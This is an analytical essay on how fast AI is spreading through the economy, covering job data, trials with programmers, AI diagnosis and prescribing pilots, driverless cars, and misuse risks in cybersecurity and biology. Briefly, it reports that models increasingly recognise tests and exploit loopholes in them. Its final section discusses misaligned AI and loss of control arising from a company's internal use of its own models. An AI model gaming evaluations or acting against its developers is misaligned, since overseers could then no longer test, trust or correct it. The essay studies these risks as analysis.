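American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an analysis by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend predicts. The gap is mostly due to firms hiring fewer people rather than workers losing their jobs.

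AI is one possible cause, but the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree. Those explanations fit the timing of at least the early part of the fall better. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and the following winter only about 4 to 5 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

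Comparing industries that use AI a lot with those that don't would give better evidence of its role, and the same report does some of this. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries where AI use was widespread, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This could reflect AI doing work that firms used to give to beginners, or a slump in the technology industry, which uses a lot of AI and had hired heavily during the pandemic.

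Researchers in Denmark could make a more careful comparison because the government keeps records of everyone's earnings and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, and linked the answers to these records. They then took the change in adopters' earnings after ChatGPT's release and subtracted the change among similar people who didn't adopt it, a method called difference-in-differences that cancels out the effect of a general boom or slump.

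They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. The updated paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release, including for intensive users, early adopters and early-career jobs. But employers had created new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and some adopters had moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to affect average pay.

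American users reported saving 5.4 percent of their time in late 2024. If Danish users saved as much, the 2 percent limit implies that they did not receive all of it as higher pay or shorter recorded hours. But the study measures earnings and hours, not output, so the gains could have gone to employers or customers, or workers could have taken longer breaks. It also stops at about the end of 2024, before most people had used an AI agent. It therefore provides strong evidence about chatbots in their first two years but very little about the systems of late 2026.

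American firms also report few job losses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 2 percent of firms had made AI-related job cuts. But cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and had spent more on adapting their operations, so the figure may be low partly because most use is still shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, a survey of firms in one region, found that AI was helping firms produce more with their existing staff. Most firms expected it to change their staffing little or not at all over the next year.

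Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is premature to claim that AI is hurting any particular group. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, goes slightly further and suggests that AI may be partly to blame for a hard job market for new graduates. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers. The Danish result for early-career jobs counts against this, but it is older, and Denmark has a different labour market.

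### Revenue

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than the measures above. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year between 2023 and 2025, to $9–10 billion. Over the last of those years, the share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by less than a third. Carollo and colleagues report that AI model makers now account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output.

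National statistics can stay flat despite such growth because it started from almost nothing. Furman's figures imply an American GDP of about $34 trillion. Anthropic's revenue could grow a hundredfold in two years to $10 billion, all from American customers, and still be only 0.03 percent of GDP, too little to notice. Another hundredfold increase over the next two years would bring it to 3 percent, which would be clearly visible.

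Revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. A firm may buy licences because its rivals have, then leave them unused. Free chatbots may be worth a lot to people but bring in no revenue. One company's sales can also rise at the expense of its competitors. But customers who renew and expand expensive contracts probably think they benefit from them, and they have better information than most survey respondents.

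Revenue grew tenfold while the number of users rose modestly, which suggests that some customers were using far more AI than before. Allen says heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. An agent that runs overnight uses a lot of paid computing power but none of its owner's working hours, so it would raise revenue without raising the share of working hours assisted by AI.

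### What the figures can detect

| Series | What it can detect | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | Firms starting to use AI, and in which functions | Weeks |
| Quarterly survey of workers | Number of users, hours assisted, and time that users think they save | Two or three months |
| AI companies' revenue | Heavy paid use, even by a few customers | Weeks or months |
| Job totals compared with past trends | A large shortfall, but not its cause | Months |
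| Danish earnings records | Changes of more than about 2 percent in adopters' pay or hours | A year or more |
| National productivity statistics | A gain of half a point or more a year, if it lasts for several years | Months for a first estimate, years to be confident |

A sudden change in the economy would therefore show up first in revenue and last in productivity. Analysts who waited for the productivity statistics could notice it several years late. They would notice it earlier by relying on revenue, but they would also mistake an ordinary investment bubble for such a change.

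"Wide but shallow" describes how the typical worker and firm use AI in 2026, but it may not describe total AI use well. Suppose that 1 percent of workers use agents to double their output, saving 40 hours a week each. That would equal 1 percent of all working hours, nearly half the total saving that Bick and colleagues measured. If the researchers count "more than 4" hours as five, they would record this saving as about 0.13 percent. Whether such a group exists, and how large it is, matters more for the speed of economic change than whether another tenth of the workforce starts using chatbots.

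The averages also cannot show whether change will take years or decades. The share of working hours that AI assists rose by about 2.2 points in roughly a year and three-quarters. AI will assist half of all working hours in roughly 35 years if that share keeps rising by the same number of points each year, but in about eight years if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

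## Experiments and deployments in particular jobs

A national average can obscure large gains from AI among a few workers, so some researchers study one job at a time. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which tasks a person may do with AI. If the AI tasks go faster, AI is very probably the reason, though the result may hold only for similar people and tasks. A simulated case measures a system's capability on a problem that someone has already written down. A deployment shows what happens to real patients or passengers, including failures that nobody thought to test for, but it rarely has a good comparison group.

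### Programmers

In an early experiment, programmers with AI built a very basic web server 56 percent faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, and those with AI took about 21 percent less time. The researchers chose the task in both experiments, and the Google team warned that its result might not carry over to other settings.

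In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied programmers doing their own work. They ran the trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with 16 developers of large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to choose any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the Claude models of early 2025.

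Becker and colleagues measured AI's effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A result of −50 percent would mean that AI halved the time. Over 246 tasks of about two hours each, the result was +19 percent, so AI slowed the developers down. (The raw averages gave +34 percent, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the researchers corrected for this.)

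The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. So when AI lengthened a 100-minute task to 119 minutes, they typically believed it had shortened it to 80. Experts were even further off, with those in economics predicting a 39 percent cut and those in machine learning 38 percent. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

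In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The AI also lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

Some of the slowdown came from the developers' misplaced trust in the AI, as well as from its mistakes. They were free to ignore it, so if they had known when it would help, they could have used it only then and lost hardly any time. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement with practice over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

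The study included only sixteen developers, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues also said that AI might greatly speed up work on small, new projects or on unfamiliar code.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, METR (2026) found that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent (plausible range: a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and the new developers' time by 4 percent (a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

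The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without it.

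Keeping even a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9.6 hours each and the other two to one hour each, which saves 21 percent of the total time. If the developer keeps those two tasks out, the measured saving is only 4 percent.

There are signs of such variation even among the tasks that developers did submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall. The estimate was 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who seemed to gain most.

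METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The refusals are some evidence of a large gain, but they aren't conclusive, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping, and some of them found that working with it took less effort.

Agents have also made the time spent on a task a worse measure of productivity. A developer can work on one task while an agent works on another, which makes it unclear how to divide the developer's hours between them. Some developers told METR that they had changed which tasks they chose, to suit what agents do well. An agent might save 20 hours on a feature that nobody would have built by hand, but the feature may not be worth 20 hours of a programmer's time.

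Neither trial covers the much more capable agents of late 2026, or the parts of a programmer's job other than programming. Rules are little obstacle here, since nobody needs a licence to write open-source code with AI. In early 2025 the obstacles were the AI's mistakes and the developers' misjudgement of it. As agents improve, the other parts of the job should become a larger obstacle.

### Simulated patients

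In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing AI with doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates existing language models to simulate a panel of clinical experts (Revell 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues tested it on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually difficult ones. They turned each case into a kind of game in which the player starts with a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis. At each turn, the player asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" with access to the full case answers the questions and supplies the test results, making up a realistic result if the case doesn't include the test. A judge then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

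MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of these cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It was right in 80 percent of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47 percent for the physicians.

In the test, the player has to choose what to find out, which is a large part of a doctor's work and missing from most medical exams. But a generalist with a baffling patient would normally ask a specialist, so 36 percent understates how well a hospital would do. Every case in the journal also has a diagnosis worth publishing. In an ordinary clinic, many patients have nothing seriously wrong with them, and a doctor who hunts for rare diseases can harm them with needless tests. (The researchers do track the cost of the tests, which partly addresses this.)

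Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that, in a study that drew on emergency-room patients, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, against 55 percent for physicians. This 12-point lead is much smaller than the 33-point lead on Microsoft's emergency cases, though the studies used different systems and different doctors. The OpenAI model also worked only from text, whereas a doctor can see and hear the patient.

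Neither study shows whether patients would get better sooner. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish patient outcomes and a hospital study is still to come. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), David Reich, the clinical chief of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, thought the OpenAI model might be ready for use. He said the open question was "how the heck do you introduce it into clinical workflows" in a way that improves care.

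### Permission to prescribe

In the same month as Microsoft's paper, the start-up Nolla Health was starting to let an AI system prescribe acne creams in Utah, a far easier task than diagnosing a journal's hardest cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the face and structured medical data to choose from treatments that people have approved in advance. It is open only to adults, and it can't treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

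Physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician checks its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations.

Microsoft's system and Nolla's differ mainly in who makes the decision. A doctor who takes a chatbot's advice still does the prescribing. Nolla's system prescribes by itself from the second stage on, so Utah had to relax rules that assume a licensed human prescribes. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company this relief for 12 months and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The state does not endorse the product and can't waive federal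 law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device needing federal review.

The early stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the first 100 patients are treated without a serious mistake, we can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 percent. After 600 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.5 percent. A rate of 0.5 percent may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

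An earlier pilot in Utah suggests how slowly such stages can go. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state had agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to check renewals for the first 250 patients as they happened, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first phase.

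The results from the first five months look fairly good. The percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first reviewer wanted more information in 65 cases; in about 22, neither the first nor a second reviewer approved |
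| Don't renew without a doctor | 280 | The AI was too cautious in 87 cases |

The system erred more often towards caution. But Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its decisions, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known about it. The state has started an independent review.

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had heard about only after the system was live. The board argued that it is best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The board and the state have since formed a joint working group.

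Rules are causing delay here, since both companies had systems ready before they could use them freely. But a regulator has a real problem, because it wants evidence from patients before it lets the AI treat patients alone, and it can get that evidence only by letting the AI treat some. Starting with acne cream is a sensible way to gather it, though a slow one if every kind of drug needs its own pilot.

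### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, has been working on the same problem for much longer. Its cars gave more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo compared its cars' record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of comparable human drivers, and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injury.

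This is far stronger evidence than any simulation, because it counts real injuries on public roads. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the trips were not randomly assigned, but a poor choice of comparison is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three over that distance even with human drivers.

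An excellent average can also hide failures in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways, after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept driving on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

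Some people will see the ban as a typical overreaction to a company that prevents injuries. I don't think the 82 percent figure can settle that. It is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and a mistake at freeway speed is more dangerous than the same mistake in city traffic. Waymo's cars also share software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in thousands. (The other side of this is that one update can correct them all, whereas human drivers have to learn separately.)

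In driving, it is hard to separate delay caused by the AI's failures from delay caused by the rules. California restricted self-driving cars because of a specific failure, and only on the kind of road where it had happened. For years, regulators have granted permission based on evidence, one city or type of road at a time, and have sometimes withdrawn it.

The economic effect remains small. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, or 270 million miles about every 45 minutes. Even if every regulator approved the cars tomorrow, Waymo would still need to build, charge and maintain far more of them.

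### Scientists

Scientists can ask AI for a hypothesis without anyone's permission, so most of their delays come from other parts of their work. In September 2026 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain (Codreanu et al., 2026). The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

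Seven hours would be about a sixth of a 40-hour week, roughly three times the saving that American users of AI reported in late 2024. Scientists may well gain more than most workers, because much of their job is reading, writing and coding. But these are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's developers were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. Another reason for caution is that Google sells AI. The answers about backlogs seem a little more trustworthy to me, because a scientist can see a list of untested ideas, but has to imagine the same week without AI to estimate the time saved.

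Research can speed up even while the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, so its backlog grew by two a month. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by ten a month, five times as fast, but it also tests 25 percent more hypotheses. We can't tell from the survey how many laboratories are testing more and how many have only piled up ideas.

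The quality of the ideas matters too. If AI can pick out the two or three hypotheses most likely to be right, a laboratory may discover more without running extra experiments, and it can safely skip testing most of its backlog. But if AI mainly adds plausible ideas that turn out to be wrong, the laboratory has to spend time ruling them out.

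## Misuse that does not depend on economic adoption

Hospitals, licensing boards and laboratories can delay AI's benefits by years, but most of those delays don't apply to someone who wants to use AI to do harm. A criminal group doesn't need a regulator's permission or an insurer's approval, and it can harm people who haven't adopted AI themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument for slow diffusion was about jobs, so they need a different argument for a low risk of misuse.

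### Why attackers face fewer obstacles

Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise. No hospital would use it to treat patients, but a fraudster who tries it on 1,000 people and fools 50 may still find it useful, because the 950 failures have almost no consequences for the fraudster. The unreliability that keeps AI out of high-stakes work is therefore a much weaker protection against misuse. Misuse also doesn't require millions of people to change how they work, as economic change does, because a single group can do serious harm.

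The risk of misuse could therefore be high even if diffusion is slow, but that doesn't show that it is high. Criminals may also be slow to change methods that already work. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share could well be higher, since victims often can't tell what tools an attacker used.

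### The balance between attackers and defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for low risk depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. A simple equation shows why both sides matter:

successful attacks = attempts × success rate

If attackers make 1,000 attempts and 2 percent succeed, they carry out 20 successful attacks. If AI triples the number of attempts and the success rate stays the same, that number rises to 60. But if defenders also use AI to cut the rate to 0.5 percent, it falls to 15.

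Narayanan and Kapoor think that better ways of finding software flaws tend to help defenders, because a software company can search its own program before releasing it and has better access to the code than outsiders do. They point to *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool. But using what a fuzzer finds takes some expertise. If AI supplies that expertise, it could help unskilled attackers more than fuzzers did.

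The adjustment can also be painful. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

The other part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is resilience. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that an AI model can't be the main defence against its own misuse, because it usually lacks the context to recognise harm. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or committing fraud. An email filter can block the fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests at places like schools and hospitals, and to reward experts who report flaws.

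They admit that the US government has done little of this. Resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can restrict an AI company with a single order. They therefore make a stronger case that good policy could keep the risk low than that the risk will be low.

### Restricting access

Thompson thought the dangers justified extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a measure is by how much it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They don't rule out such measures, but they want much better justification for them.

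Their main precedent is the effort to control the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make. In their view, AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are widely known. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the best closed ones.

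Restricting the leading companies would therefore gain a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open-weight models too, and perhaps license every powerful new model. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that such powers would keep growing, since later technologies would raise the same problem. They also warn that if a country relied on restrictions and neglected its other defences, a cheaper way to train models could suddenly leave it exposed.

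Nuclear control was expensive, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years, and many people would consider that worth the expense. A better objection to similar controls on AI is the lack of a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan regard American limits on chip exports as a modest measure. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

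They also cite American attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The government feared that encryption would help criminals, but it became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a good example of how restricting a technology can weaken defenders. It is a poorer guide to technologies that might help someone kill millions of people, because the worst plausible result of leaving encryption unrestricted was much less severe.

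### Abilities that nobody foresaw

Thompson wanted extraordinary measures partly because AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. A company might train a model to be better at general programming and find out only afterwards how good it has become at attacking computers. Society can't easily prepare for a particular ability before anyone knows about it.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives some support to this worry. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Kapoor was one of its writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. It found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore release a model without noticing a dangerous ability.

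But unexpected abilities also make restrictions hard to target. A regulator can't ban a model for an ability nobody has found, so a precautionary rule would have to cover powerful models in general, perhaps by delaying their release while more people test them. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention and think it could give defenders time to prepare, so they and Thompson may disagree less about this than the word "extraordinary" suggests.

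General resilience protects against some surprises. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better protected against any kind of attack. Resilience helps less if the first attack is enormous or the damage is permanent, because survivors can learn from a disaster only after it has happened. Thompson's argument therefore seems strongest for the rarest and worst harms.

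### Software flaws in 2026

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence about the balance so far, because security companies count both the flaws people find and those attackers use. Each publicly recorded software vulnerability gets an entry, called a CVE, in a common list. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count gave 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

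Attackers used only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. The share was 1.3 percent (14 of 1,061) among flaws found with AI, so attackers didn't seem especially drawn to those. In November VulnCheck still put the overall share at about 1.4 percent.

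This is good evidence against the simplest fear, that every new flaw AI finds becomes a new attack. But the number of flaws attacked can still rise, because 1.4 percent of a larger total is a larger number. If the share held until mid-November, attackers had by then started using about 1,400 flaws that year, nearly three times the first-half figure.

The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now add entries to the list. Attacks also tend to come well after publication. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. If publications rise quickly,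 the data won't yet include attacks on many of the newest flaws.

The number of attacked flaws is a better measure, but the available counts differ on how fast it is growing. The Next Web reports that attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and attacked between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*). That is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The researchers thought AI might be helping attackers exploit flaws that already had a published fix.

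None of these counts measures damage, because each flaw counts once whether attackers use it against a single company or ten thousand hospitals.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to its powerful Mythos model so they can find software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows the progress of those searches as of 2 November.

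| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| AI models report a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reports it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 |

(Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, without the outside review.)

The AI found flaws far faster than people could fix them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws since then. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers that were not marked as fixed. By either count, maintainers had fixed between 4 and 13 percent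 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and Techzine reports that some asked Anthropic to slow down. They also have to sort real flaws from false alarms. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, looked into 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. So the thousands of unfixed reports overstate the number of serious dangers.

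Big software companies have done much better. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many fixes as usual. The public ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026), so it understates what the project has achieved. By October the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

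A security fix, or *patch*, protects only those who install it, so it has to spread through the economy much as any other technology does. Somebody has to hear about it, check that it won't break anything, get approval and find a time to switch the system off. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that the ratings company Moody's found that flaws already under attack took a median of 87 days to patch. Attackers can be much quicker. Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

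Suppose 10,000 organisations have the same flaw, and they install the fix at a constant rate with a median of 87 days. The share still exposed after t days is

exposed share = 2^(−t/87)

After a week, about 9,500 organisations are still exposed, and after a year about 550. If the median patching time fell to 30 days, about 8,500 would still be exposed after a week. Patching three times as fast would greatly shorten the time organisations stay exposed, but it would hardly help against an attacker who starts within days.

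The slowest organisations can stay exposed for years. Data on 1,293 firms show that between 86 and 97 percent of their open serious flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). These figures may overstate how slowly firms fix flaws, because they leave out flaws that were fixed quickly. A firm that discovers 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 immediately and never fixes the other five will have 120 open flaws after two years, 88 percent of them more than 90 days old. That firm is still exposed, because an attacker may need only one open flaw.

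Organizations that are slow to adopt AI are therefore likely to be slow to defend themselves too. A hospital with old equipment, few technical staff and a long approval process will struggle to install a fix for the same reasons it struggles to introduce an AI system. The limits on the speed of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also apply to much of the resilience they recommend. The main exception is software that updates itself, such as a web browser or an online service, because the supplier can protect most customers without waiting for them to act.

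These delays also make a head start of even a few months valuable. If a fix is available from the beginning, about half of the organisations in the example will have installed it after three months, and about three-quarters after six. Restricting a new model for that long could help a lot if defenders used the time. Glasswing combines the two approaches by limiting access to a powerful model while defenders use it to find and fix flaws.

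### Biological misuse

AI can give people information about biology, but a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that people normally learn in a laboratory. These are bottlenecks in the same sense as those that limit economic growth, so much better information might make little difference to an attacker who lacks them.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to put defences at these physical steps. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track access to dangerous materials. Such measures work whether an attacker gets help from AI, the internet or a textbook. The 2025 essay concludes that biological terrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk. That conclusion is premature, because AI can answer follow-up questions and explain mistakes, which a web page can't. How much this matters depends on whether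 would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge or practical skill.

In early 2026, the evidence on whether AI models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons was incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help, which is different from showing that the models would provide it. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

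Waiting is especially risky for rare events. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths a year, yet about 95 percent of decades would pass without an attack. We can also learn little about the odds from a few years without a disaster. Even if the chance of an attack were 10 percent a year, there would be about a two in three chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

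Economic data would not show that an attack was coming. The attackers might use less AI than a small law firm does, so until the attack, growth, employment and wages could be the same as they would have been without it.

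## Automated AI research and loss of control before wide adoption

An AI company's own researchers can use a new model as soon as training ends, before any hospital or law firm can buy it. If a catastrophe could start inside the company, slow adoption in the rest of the economy would do little to prevent it.

### Does the danger come from deployment?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for Knight Columbia depends on the premise that AI helps or harms people mainly through its deployment, and much less through its development. They therefore don't consider faster progress in AI methods directly relevant to AI's effects. In the 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they apply this even to AI that improves itself. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

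Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a safe transition depends on organisations handing over important work in stages, so that a system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. Slow diffusion makes these stages longer, which gives people more time to notice and fix faults, but it gives them no extra time if the danger arises before the first stage.

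The argument that slow diffusion delays the danger assumes that AI must be deployed before it can cause a catastrophe. This is probably true if deployment includes a company's internal use, such as running thousands of copies of an unreleased model to develop its successor. But slow diffusion is then no longer reassuring, because a company can start using its own model immediately. If deployment means only use by customers, slow diffusion would delay the danger, but the assumption is harder to believe.

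Anthropic evidently worries about its own use of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes the claim that some kinds of *misalignment* are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through use inside the company. (A misaligned AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users.)

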